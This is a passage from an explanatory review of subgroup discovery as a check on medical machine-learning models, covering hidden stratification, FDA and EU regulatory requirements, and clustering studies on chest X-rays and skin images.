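# Subgroup discovery as a safeguard in validating and monitoring machine-learning models

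## Why an average and a list of named groups can both miss a failure

A machine-learning model learns from examples to make predictions, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Before anyone relies on the model, its developers test it on cases with known answers and report how often it was right, usually overall and then for a few groups such as men and women. Subgroup discovery adds an algorithm that searches the cases for groups on which the model does unusually badly, without anyone having to name the groups beforehand. Most of the research comes from medicine, where such a group can consist of patients whose disease the model misses.

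A small calculation shows why the usual report can miss such a group. Suppose a model classifies 20,000 cases. It is right 95% of the time on 19,000 of them and 60% of the time on the other 1,000, which share a feature that nobody recorded. Suppose also that men and women each make up half of the 20,000 cases and half of the weak group.

| Group | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20,000 | 18,650 | 93.25% |
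| Men | 10,000 | 9,325 | 93.25% |
| Women | 10,000 | 9,325 | 93.25% |
| Weak group | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Everyone outside the weak group | 19,000 | 18,050 | 95% |

The developer can compute only the first three rows. The weak group lowers the average by less than two points, and the split by sex does not reveal it.

An even split is the extreme case, but an uneven one can still hide most of the failure. If *w* is the share of a named group's members who belong to the weak group, the accuracy in that named group is 0.95 − 0.35*w*. If 700 of the weak cases are men and 300 are women, *w* is 7% for men and 3% for women, and the accuracies are 92.55% and 93.95%. The 35-point failure appears as a difference of 1.4 points, which a reviewer could reasonably judge harmless.

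Splitting by one attribute at a time also misses a weakness that appears only in a combination of attributes. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) reports such groups in hospital records. Crossing the attributes helps only until the groups become too small to assess reliably. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 full combinations, so 20,000 cases would average about 20 per combination.

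### Metrics and data

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, has a drawback for comparing groups. It moves with prevalence, the share of a group that truly has the condition. Two other metrics keep the sick and the healthy apart. Sensitivity is the share of true positive cases that the model catches, and specificity is the share of true negative cases that it clears. Accuracy is a weighted mean of the two:

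accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

A model can have the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups but different accuracy, because accuracy also depends on how common the disease is. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, accuracy is 0.915 in a group where 10% of people have the disease and 0.775 in a group where half do. The accuracy gap is 14 points, even though the model is equally accurate for sick people in both groups and equally accurate for healthy people.

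Many studies also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). A model typically gives each case a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. The AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so it needs no threshold, and 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists sensitivity, specificity and AUROC as metrics that differences in prevalence do not affect. All three can still change with the mix of cases. It is worth finding a group whose disease is harder to see, because the model will have lower sensitivity for that group even at the same prevalence.

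In this literature, "performance gap" can mean either the difference between the best and worst groups or the difference between one group and everyone outside it. The best-to-worst gap tends to grow with the number of groups, even when the groups are random, so a gap across fifteen groups is hard to compare directly with a gap between two.

Developers fit a model on training data, adjust its settings on tuning data, and measure the finished model on test data, which should be separate. Petrick and colleagues, of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), want test data to come from different patients and different clinical sites, because randomly splitting one hospital's images gives two halves that resemble each other more than they would resemble images from elsewhere. Deployment data are the inputs a model receives once it is in use, often without correct answers.

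AI developers often use "validation" to mean tuning, as the FDA notes in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). In US device regulation, the word means confirming with objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. The case for subgroup discovery concerns validation in the regulatory sense. It also concerns monitoring, which the FDA's digital-health glossary describes as regularly collecting and analysing data on how a deployed system performs in real-world settings. Monitoring is partly meant to catch drift, a change over time or between sites in the data or in the model's performance.

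Traditional subgroup analysis reports performance for groups defined in advance from metadata, which are recorded facts about each case, such as the patient's age or the type of scanner. Petrick and colleagues write that the groups in FDA submissions reflect patient demographics, image acquisition conditions, the type or presentation of the disease, or some mixture of these. They add that such analyses "generally require prior knowledge of the important subgroups".

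Subgroup discovery doesn't require most of that knowledge. For images or text, a neural network usually first converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. A clustering algorithm then sorts the embeddings into groups. The evaluator computes the model's metrics for each group, and a person examines the groups with the worst results to work out what their members have in common. For tables of patient records, an algorithm can instead search for groups defined by combinations of recorded attributes, such as male patients with dementia. Engineers often call the resulting groups slices.

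### Hidden stratification and two remedies by hand

The term "hidden stratification" comes from genetics, where it means unrecognised variation within a population that complicates genomic analysis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) applied it to medical AI, where it means any difference among cases that affects a model's performance but appears in neither the labels nor the metadata. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look and behave differently, but developers commonly train and test models on that one coarse label.

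The paper's best-known example concerns pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. An existing model, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, had an AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. Doctors commonly treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had one. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so the model did worst on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. More test images with the same mix of patients would only have made the 0.87 more precise. The paper interprets the drain as a spurious cue, but acknowledges that small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle enough for radiologists to miss them too, which may exaggerate the difference.

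A group's size is also a poor guide to its importance. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon describe a hypothetical trial in which doctors and an AI system each detect 95% of cancers, and an aggressive subtype makes up 5% of all disease. The system could detect 95% of cancers and still miss every case of that subtype. Doctors train hard to spot rare, dangerous disease, but a model trained on "cancer" as a single class has no information about which mistakes do the most harm.

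Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried two manual remedies. In one, schema completion, experts draw up a finer list of subclasses and label the test cases accordingly. When a radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures, a model with an overall sensitivity of 0.981 had a sensitivity of only 0.900 on the 38 subtle ones. Schema completion misses any subclass that the expert leaves out, and a new treatment can make the list out of date. Testing every subclass can also take too much data. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon cite a skin-cancer study that described more than 2,000 diagnostic categories but tested on three broad ones. Adequate test sets for every subtype would have required more data than the training set contained.

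The other remedy is error auditing, in which an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. A radiologist found the chest-drain problem this way, after reviewing the missed pneumothoraces and noticing how many had no drain. An audit doesn't need a list of groups in advance, but it depends on what one person notices, and a rare group may contribute too few errors for anyone to spot. Subbaswamy and colleagues consider error auditing labour-intensive, and they consider schema completion impractical when there are many complex subgroups.

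The researchers in the 2020 study also made an early attempt to automate the search. They clustered the test images of each class by the model's internal features and compared a cluster with many errors against a cluster with few. The method worked for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. It failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays, where the known subclasses were almost equally common in both clusters. The researchers called the technique a first attempt and did not rule out that only slow human review would work. But they recommended that regulators certify no model for deployment without careful testing for hidden stratification.

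### The proposal and its premises

Five years later, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, a group based in Bern, used a newer clustering method to find subgroups automatically. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), they concluded that discovery should "accompany traditional subgroup analysis as an additional safeguard" during validation and deployment. They repeated the recommendation in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), after a fuller study of chest X-rays. In that study, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to about 0.9 across discovered groups and from 0.80 to 0.94 across named ones.

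Subgroup discovery, in the words of the 2026 paper, "complements rather than replaces" evaluation by predefined socio-demographic groups. Keeping both makes statistical sense because a discovered cluster that is half men and half women will hide a difference between the sexes, just as the split by sex hid the weak group in the opening example. The chest X-ray clusters of 2025 did not match sex, age and ethnicity well. People also have reasons to ask whether a model serves women as well as men, whatever groups an algorithm finds, and current reporting guidelines call for analyses of that kind.

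The recommendation rests on six premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Metadata miss important groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, makes the point that clinically relevant failures do not always align with the metadata developers have to hand. Bissoto and colleagues give patient sex as an example: on chest X-rays, differences between men and women often come from correlated factors such as tubes and lines. How much metadata miss will vary from one dataset to another. A hospital that records scanner, devices and disease subtype has less left to discover.

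2. Discovery finds those groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises a doubt about clustering on embeddings. Training pushes a deep network to disregard nuisance variation, so a group that differs only in some detail of image acquisition may leave little trace in the numbers. Bissoto and colleagues take their embeddings from a separate, general-purpose model, which may retain more. Real data come with no answer key for hidden groups, so researchers often plant an artificial mark in some images and check whether the algorithm recovers it. Success there is weaker evidence about groups that differ subtly.

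3. The findings are not chance or an artefact of the method. A search through many groups always returns a worst one. If a model were right 93% of the time on every kind of case, and someone drew 1,000 random groups of 100 cases, the worst would typically score about 84%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran a control for this on a benchmark of everyday photographs. When they shuffled the subclass labels, the variance in accuracy between subclasses fell by 66% on average. The real subclasses clearly mattered, but about a third of the variance remained among groups that meant nothing. Researchers can guard against chance by finding candidate groups in a discovery set and measuring them again in a separate holdout set. That does not remove a gap which the method itself builds in. Bissoto and colleagues include the model's own predictions in the clustering, and a cluster made up almost entirely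 of positive predictions will show high sensitivity and low specificity on any data.

4. Someone can understand the findings and act on them. A cluster arrives without a name, and a developer who wants to collect more cases of the same kind first has to know what kind it is. Bissoto and colleagues could not fully explain several of their groups. They argue that a hospital can still refer patients in such a group to a specialist. This seems right, provided that the software can recognise a member at the time of use and that the specialists have room for the extra cases.

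5. The method works after release. Bissoto and colleagues removed the true labels from the clustering step, so that the algorithm can place a new patient in a group before anyone knows the diagnosis. If the model did badly on that group in validation, the placement can serve as a warning. The warning rests on past performance, however. To learn whether the model has since become worse, someone needs fresh labels, and Subbaswamy and colleagues note that a model may meet subgroups after release that were absent during development.

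6. The cost is acceptable. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected expense to keep schema completion and error auditing from wide use. An algorithm reduces the human work without ending it, since an expert still has to examine whatever it returns, false alarms included. Data cost money too. If a weak group makes up 5% of patients, a test set of 2,000 contains about 100 of them, and if one in ten of those has the disease, the estimate of sensitivity rests on ten people.

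## What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for now

US and European rules do not require developers to use an algorithm to search for subgroups where a model performs poorly, and neither do the main reporting guidelines for medical AI. Most of these texts call for results by groups that can be named beforehand. None of them forbids a search, and a search would be a sensible way to meet one broad European duty.

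### The FDA's draft guidance

The most detailed text is the draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that the FDA issued in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the next twelve months. The word "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation, so even the final version will not bind manufacturers, who may take another approach that satisfies the law.

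The draft recommends subgroup results at several points. The analysis plan for a validation study should generally cover patients' sex, age, race and ethnicity, disease variables, the clinical site and the equipment that collected the data. Where relevant, it should also cover the user's skill, the device's settings and other confounding factors. The labelling, which includes the instructions for use, should describe how performance varies across important subgroups, with confidence intervals for all estimates. A manufacturer without demographic data should explain why, and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

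Under the draft, a manufacturer that makes a specific claim about a subgroup needs enough patients in it to support the claim statistically. Otherwise, it needs only "reasonable numbers", which can be small. In a hypothetical example in an appendix, a device screens for "Disease X" using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and its validation study has 25,000 patients at five sites. Of these patients, 0.3%, or 75 people, are Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander. If 20% of the group have the disease, as in the whole sample, the group's sensitivity would be estimated from only 15 patients. Detecting 13 of the 15 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 96%, so the estimate would be imprecise even though the group was named in advance.

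The example has separate tables for race, age, ECG machine and hospital, and every sensitivity in them lies between 81.6% and 85.4%. As in the opening calculation, these tables would not reveal a group with low sensitivity if its members were spread evenly across the categories.

The FDA warns in its draft guidance that good performance in some subgroups can mask poor performance in others. It also warns that a model may learn spurious features that hurt its performance for particular disease subtypes or demographic groups, and that this is hard to spot in a complex model. Both warnings support looking for more subgroups, but the draft's sections on validation, labelling and monitoring do not mention an algorithm that searches for them.

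Current guidance comes closest to asking for subgroup discovery in its advice on quality-control software. Some devices reject poor-quality inputs before the model processes them, and the rejected cases may be the difficult ones. A skin-disease app that rejects more photographs can therefore look more accurate than a rival with the same diagnostic model. The FDA recommends examining the rejected cases and recalculating performance as if the model had got all of them wrong. As in subgroup discovery, an algorithm picks out a group that no demographic table would show, but here the manufacturer already knows where to look.

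The draft also states that "post-hoc analysis may bias the performance assessment", so manufacturers should fix the protocol and statistical plan before the study starts. A subgroup discovered in the validation data would therefore only weakly support a claim that the device works well. Manufacturers could still disclose it in the labelling as a known limitation. They could also include it in a model card, an optional summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits, where the draft suggests listing "known biases or failure modes". But if a device poses a significant risk to a subpopulation of its intended users, the draft states that disclosing the risk may not control it adequately.

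Manufacturers can ask the FDA about novel validation methods before submitting a device, so they can propose subgroup discovery, but they are not required to use it.

Once a device is on the market, US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The FDA also recommends a plan for tracking the device's performance and the likely causes of any change, such as shifts in patient demographics, disease prevalence or input data. It generally does not require a plan for a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. It may require one for a new type of device, and it can make one a condition of premarket approval, a separate and more demanding route.

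In the Disease X example, software recalculates performance every six months and emails the manufacturer and the site if the result is out of range. The example includes monitoring by site but no separate calculation for groups of patients. A model could become much worse for 5% of patients without moving a site's overall figure enough to trigger the email.

The FDA may address some of this separately for newer systems. In August, it issued a discussion paper to seek views on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

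### European law

Article 83 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which already applies, requires a manufacturer to gather and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the device's risk. The manufacturer must use the results to update its assessment of benefits and risks and to decide on corrective action. Article 84 requires a written surveillance plan, and an annex requires the plan to include suitable indicators and threshold values. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) points out that a manufacturer therefore has to keep its evidence up to date after the device goes on sale.

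Neither article mentions subgroups of patients, whether named or discovered. A manufacturer could make sensitivity in a discovered subgroup one of its indicators, or it could track only overall figures and argue that they are enough to reassess benefit and risk.

The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These apply to a medical device if an independent body must assess it before sale and it either is an AI system or contains one as a safety component. The industry had long asked whether devices already regulated under the MDR would also face these duties. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a political agreement of May 2026 settled that they will.

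The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that developers need for compliance were late. According to the European Parliament's summary, the duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products under sectoral safety law from 2 August 2028. Medical devices are in the second group, so the later date applies to them.

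Article 10 requires training, validation and test sets to be sufficiently representative, including of the groups on whom people will use the system. Developers must also examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. This requirement leaves more room for subgroup discovery than any of the other rules, because a bias that affects health need not involve a legally protected group. For example, X-ray data dominated by cases with chest drains could well put patients with an untreated collapsed lung at risk, although they are not a legally protected group. Developers can choose how to examine the data.

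Articles 13 to 15 concern the finished system:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstance that may create a risk to health. "When appropriate", they must also state its performance for specific people or groups.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limitations and notice unexpected performance. A list of weak subgroups would help them, but the article does not call for one.
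- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, without specifying a breakdown by group.

Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check whether it still complies with the Act. A device manufacturer can build this into its surveillance under the MDR.

The wording of Article 13 could discourage manufacturers from searching for weak subgroups. A manufacturer that finds one has to disclose it as a known circumstance that may create a risk, while one that never searches has less to disclose, unless a regulator decides that the weakness was foreseeable. The FDA's recommendation that labelling describe "all known limitations" has the same drawback. Requiring manufacturers to state whether and how they searched would reduce the incentive not to search.

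The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, which would include hospitals, and to developers and users of other AI. The change mainly helps traditional subgroup analysis, though the same attributes can also help explain a discovered cluster.

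Some of this may change before 2028. Under the amending law, the European Commission may limit particular AI Act duties where sectoral law, such as the MDR, protects people equally well. The delayed standards could also give more detail on how to look for bias.

### Reporting guidelines for research

Three further texts guide researchers but are not legally binding. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for papers that develop or test clinical prediction models, calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones. It also covers differences between "clusters", meaning units such as hospitals or countries, not groups found by clustering on embeddings. FUTURE-AI (2025), a consensus guideline on trustworthy medical AI, advises developers to identify likely sources of bias early, collect the relevant attributes and evaluate fairness across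 them. Reviewers use PROBAST+AI (2025) to judge the quality and risk of bias of prediction-model studies.

Bissoto and colleagues interpret such guidelines as a call to identify and annotate potential sources of bias throughout development. They object that annotation takes time and staff, and that privacy limits it. None of the three guidelines requires an algorithmic search for subgroups, but a paper that follows TRIPOD+AI could report a subgroup found this way alongside the sociodemographic ones.

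| Text | Force for medical devices | Groups named in advance | Groups found by algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Draft, and non-binding even when final | Recommended | Permitted |
| MDR, Articles 83 and 84 | Binding now | Not mentioned | Permitted |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding from August 2028 | Data must represent them | Permitted, as one way to examine data for bias |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Binding from August 2028 | Required "when appropriate" | Permitted; disclosure may be required once known |
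| AI Act, Articles 14, 15 and 72 | Binding from August 2028 | Not specified | Permitted |
| TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary | Requested for key subgroups | Permitted |
| FUTURE-AI | Voluntary | Recommended | Permitted |
| PROBAST+AI | Voluntary | Part of judging bias | Not addressed |

### What manufacturers report

Published information about devices falls far short of even the traditional analysis. A 2024 scoping review of AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market, cited by Bissoto and colleagues, found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 1% with information on socioeconomic factors, and fewer than 19% with information on age subgroups.

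The share that reported performance by race may be even lower, because a manufacturer can describe the ethnic mix of its study without reporting how well the device worked for each group. But a manufacturer may also give the FDA analyses that it never publishes. The review also predates the 2025 draft guidance, and the market has grown quickly. By May 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,247 AI devices, 523 of them in the previous two years.

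The low figures could be used to argue for or against requiring subgroup discovery. Asking manufacturers for clusters may seem premature if they do not publish results by age, but missing metadata are a reason to use a method that can work without them. Regulators should probably require the basic tables first, since these take little effort wherever the attributes exist, and not accept an algorithmic search as an excuse for omitting them.

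### The case for naming groups in advance

Ardic and Dinc, whose review compares US, EU and UK rules for heart devices, argue that subgroup monitoring should be "prespecified, interpretable, and actionable". Before a device goes into use, they want its monitoring plan to set a minimum sample size, a tolerated performance gap and a response, such as investigation, recalibration, limited retraining or a return to the previous version. Besides age and sex, their subgroups cover technical factors such as scanner manufacturer and image quality. This is expert advice, and they present their templates as conceptual, not as validated tools.

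There is a strong case for their position, starting with the people whom discrimination law protects. Ardic and Dinc describe a commercial algorithm that helped allocate care in the United States. It used the cost of patients' care to estimate their need, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to others with the same risk score. A search for groups whose costs the algorithm predicted badly might have found nothing, because the fault was in choosing to predict cost. Someone had to check specifically whether Black patients were sicker than their scores indicated.

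Naming the groups before the study also stops a manufacturer from choosing them to suit the results. Suppose a device detects 90% of disease in patients under 60 and in those aged 60 to 74, but only 70% in those aged 75 and over. If 800 of the diseased patients are aged 60 to 74 and 200 are older, merging them into one "60 and over" group gives a sensitivity of 86%, which shrinks the apparent gap from 20 points to 4. A manufacturer that has to fix its age bands in advance could still choose convenient ones.

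The opposite error is to report a gap that is only noise. With twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. An analyst who lists the twenty groups in advance can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for a gap in each one. Subgroup discovery involves choices that are harder to count. An evaluator who tries ten different numbers of clusters with each of five kinds of embedding has run 50 analyses, and readers cannot correct for that if they see only one.

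Fixed groups also make products easier to compare. The 510(k) route depends on comparison with an existing device, and a buyer may want to know which of two products works better for women over 70. Both manufacturers mean the same thing by "women over 70", although the comparison is only fair if the products were tested on similar patients. A cluster found for one product has no counterpart in another, because clusters depend on the data, the embedding and often the model's own predictions.

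Finally, users understand named groups. A doctor who reads that a device is less reliable in patients under 40 knows when to be careful. If the weak spot is a region of embedding space instead, the doctor won't know which patients it covers unless the software flags them.

### Specifying the search in advance

Developers can answer most of the statistical objection by specifying in advance how they will search for groups, even though they can't list the discovered groups beforehand. The protocol can fix the embedding model, the clustering method, the number of clusters, the smallest group worth reporting, the metric, the size of gap that calls for action, and the split between the discovery and holdout sets. Once the developer has found a group in the discovery set and frozen its definition, it counts as prespecified for the holdout set.

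Subgroup discovery would fit the FDA's draft quite well. A manufacturer could run the search on its development data, then add the groups where the model performs poorly to the validation study's analysis plan, alongside age and sex. These groups would be tested like any other subgroup, and nobody would have looked at the test data early.

US regulation already has a similar arrangement for software updates. Under a predetermined change control plan, which Ardic and Dinc describe in detail, a manufacturer specifies which parts of a model may change and how it will test each change, without knowing exactly what the changed model will look like. Such a plan shows that regulators can accept a procedure before they know its outcome. The parallel is imperfect because the plan limits the changes, whereas a subgroup search is meant to find something unexpected.

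Specifying the search answers the other arguments less well. Two manufacturers could follow the same protocol and still find different groups. A frozen cluster may still be impossible to describe, in which case it fails the "interpretable" criterion and is harder to make "actionable". These are further reasons to keep the named groups and report discovered ones next to them, in a format readers can check.

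Scientists at the FDA's device centre have contributed to research on automated subgroup discovery. Petrick and colleagues discussed it in a 2023 paper on medical imaging, and staff from the centre worked with Subbaswamy on AFISP, a method that searches hospital records for subgroups on which a model performs poorly. Neither paper is agency policy, and the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, which came after both, does not ask manufacturers to use automated discovery.

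## Chest X-rays and skin images: subgroups found by clustering

Two studies by Bissoto and colleagues, from 2025 and 2026, are the main test of subgroup discovery on medical images. Both use a simplified form of the clustering method from *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). In both, the model's accuracy varied far more between discovered groups than between named ones, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. But the method sorts patients partly by the model's own predictions, and any imperfect model will appear to perform badly on a group made up of positive predictions. This probably explains the largest gaps in the two studies.

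### The simplified Domino method

The X-ray model in both studies looks for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The validation set serves as the discovery set and the test set as the holdout set. The search takes five steps:

1. CLIP, a general-purpose network that learned from 400 million images and their captions, turns each image into an embedding.
2. Principal component analysis shortens the embedding while keeping most of the variation between images. The original Domino shortens it to 128 numbers.
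3. The evaluator adds the model's prediction for each image, as a probability of disease.
4. A Gaussian mixture model divides the validation images into 15 groups. It describes each group by its share of the images, the centre and spread of its embeddings, and its mix of positive and negative predictions. It adjusts these descriptions until they fit the data as well as possible.
5. The fitted mixture assigns each test image to a group, and the evaluator calculates the model's accuracy and other metrics for that group.

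In step 4, the best fit is the one that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here *i* runs over the images and *j* over the 15 groups. P(j) is the group's share of the images. P(zᵢ | j) and P(ŷᵢ | j) are the likelihoods of the image's embedding and of the model's prediction, given group *j*. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much the predictions count. At γ = 0, the groups depend only on what the images look like.

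Suppose that 90% of the predictions in one group are positive, and 10% in another. A positive prediction then favours the first group by 9 to 1 if γ is 1, and by about 3.5 billion to 1 if γ is 10. An embedding of 128 numbers can favour the second group by about 10 billion to 1 if the image lies at that group's centre and the first group's centre is 0.6 standard deviations away on every number. In this example, predictions and images have roughly equal influence when γ is 10, and the predictions far outweigh the images when γ is 50.

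Bissoto and colleagues set γ to 10 for X-rays and 50 for skin images. To choose these values, they raised γ and tracked both the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups and purity, the extent to which the members of a group share a known attribute. The gap grew before purity fell, so they stopped just before purity dropped sharply. This rule favours wide gaps. The gap's growth with γ is also an early sign that the predictions help to create it.

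The original Domino also includes the true label in the formula, with the same exponent, so it tends to group mistakes of one kind, such as false alarms. It fits 25 clusters and returns the ones where labels and predictions disagree most. The simplified version leaves out the labels, so it can run on undiagnosed patients. This also makes its results more credible. With labels in the formula, the algorithm could put a test image in a group because the model had got it wrong, and the grouping itself would then produce the group's low accuracy.

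Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the original Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a trained model and a weak group known in advance. It found the weak group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) have since outperformed it on the same benchmark with a new method, described in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. They measured precision at 10, the share of a discovered group's ten most confident members that belong to the known weak group. For rare kinds of image, their method scored 61.1%, Domino 52.5% and an older method called Spotlight 28.7%. These scores may not carry over to the simplified version, which uses less information.

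In the original study, embeddings from a separate network worked better than the internal features of the model under test, by nearly 15 points of precision on everyday photographs. This fits the concern in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that training strips a network's own features of nuisance variation. The original study also tested a deliberately naive baseline that ignored the images and sorted cases only by their true label and the model's prediction. This baseline beat Domino at finding groups where a model had relied on an accompanying feature, such as a chest drain. Neither study by Bissoto and colleagues reports such a baseline.

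### Tests with a known answer

Bissoto and colleagues first tried the simplified method on X-rays to which they had added two marks, a hospital tag in the bottom left corner and bright vertical lines. In the training and validation data, each mark appeared with probability *p* on images of enlarged hearts and with probability 1 − *p* on the others, for *p* of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. In the test data, each mark was equally common in both groups, so a model that had learned to rely on the marks would make mistakes.

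At *p* = 0.8, a mark multiplies the odds of disease by four when it is present and divides them by four when it is absent. Having both marks therefore multiplies the odds by 16, having neither divides them by 16, and having only one leaves them unchanged. On the test data, a model that relies on the marks should raise false alarms on images with both and miss disease on images with neither.

The researchers treated the lines as recorded and the tag as unrecorded. Splitting the test images by the lines alone showed a much smaller gap in accuracy than splitting by both marks, because each half still mixed tagged and untagged images. The clustering had no information about either mark, but it produced groups for all four combinations, and the purest groups had roughly the accuracy of the combination they matched.

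This is good evidence that the method can recover a conspicuous feature that strongly influences the model. The researchers call the marks "highly impactful features by design".

In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) ran a more realistic test on another large X-ray collection. They used Domino with the true labels kept in, and induced three faults by manipulating the training data. In the first, medical devices were misleadingly linked to the absence of a pneumothorax. In the second, side views made up only 2% of the training images of enlarged hearts. In the third, 30% of the positive labels on frontal views were flipped. They repeated each experiment 100 times and compared Domino's precision at 10 with a baseline that needs no clustering, the share of all the model's mistakes that had the relevant feature.

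| Induced fault | Domino, images only | No clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading link with devices | 57% | 47% |
| Too few side views | 62% | 30% |
| Wrong labels on frontal views | 67% | 67% |

Clustering helped a lot with the rare view, somewhat with the devices and not at all with the wrong labels. Even these figures overstate how well it works, because Liu and colleagues reported the best of up to five groups in each run and used the known answer to pick it, which an evaluator looking for an unknown fault can't do. The test sets were also small, with 300 images each.

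### Results on unaltered images

The 2025 study then applied the simplified method to two real datasets. CheXpertPlus contains 223,228 chest X-rays with 20 recorded attributes. SLICE-3D contains about 401,000 images of skin lesions, which a model had to classify as malignant or benign.

On the X-rays, clustering consistently found groups where the model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. Metadata did not reveal any group that weak. On the skin images, clustering found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions where the model was right only 5% of the time. The skin groups matched lesion colour and size well, but splitting the images by those attributes did not reveal a comparable failure.

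The comparison with metadata was not quite fair. For each image, Bissoto and colleagues averaged the model's accuracy across every named group to which the patient belonged. In the 2026 study, for example, accuracy was 0.83 for Black patients, 0.87 for women, 0.91 for patients under 60 and 0.89 for X-rays taken from back to front. A back-to-front X-ray of a Black woman under 60 would get 0.875, almost exactly the overall accuracy, so the average would hide the low accuracy for Black patients. The researchers also averaged accuracies for the discovered groups, but across repeated runs of the same method, which probably differ less than groupings by sex, age and race do.

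Reviewers of the 2025 paper asked how many images were in each group and whether the differences were statistically significant. Bissoto and colleagues promised to add the group sizes and left the significance tests to follow-up work. The 2026 study includes the sizes and the tests, and reports results for each metadata group separately.

That study used the same X-ray collection, with 22,281 test images. Overall, the model had an accuracy of 0.87, a sensitivity of 0.47, a specificity of 0.94 and an AUROC of 0.86. It therefore missed more than half of the enlarged hearts at the chosen threshold.

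| | 15 discovered groups | 17 metadata groups |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Prevalence | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Significant difference in accuracy | 11 of 15 | 8 of 17 |
| Significant difference in sensitivity | 7 of 15 | 6 of 17 |

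The ranges for metadata come from the paper's text, but its results table has slightly higher maximums, an accuracy of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.91, both for patients with a pneumothorax. The significance tests compare each group with all images outside it and correct for the number of comparisons. Only one group in the study, a discovered group labelled A5, had a significantly different AUROC.

For Black patients, sensitivity was 0.60, 13 points above average, and specificity was 5 points below average. None of the discovered clusters stood out as consisting mainly of Black patients, so a report on the clusters alone, without the named groups, would have left out these differences.

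Bissoto and colleagues repeated the search with BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and text. Eyuboglu and colleagues had warned that ordinary CLIP was likely to represent X-rays poorly, and had trained their own embeddings on X-rays and radiologists' reports. Yet the two versions of CLIP exposed similar gaps. With BiomedCLIP, accuracy across groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.94 and AUROC from 0.67 to 0.86. The groups' members differed more. Several BiomedCLIP groups were linked to lung conditions such as fluid around the lung, and one to older patients. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that embeddings learned from everyday images are good enough to expose meaningful gaps, but that follows only if the gaps come from the embeddings.

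### Chance and group size

Chance alone widens the measured gap between the best and worst groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that all the common summaries of differences between groups are biased upwards in this way, especially when some groups are small. On a standard income dataset, the usual summaries indicated significant differences between groups, but a corrected estimate did not.

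For the variance between groups, the size of the bias is known exactly:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

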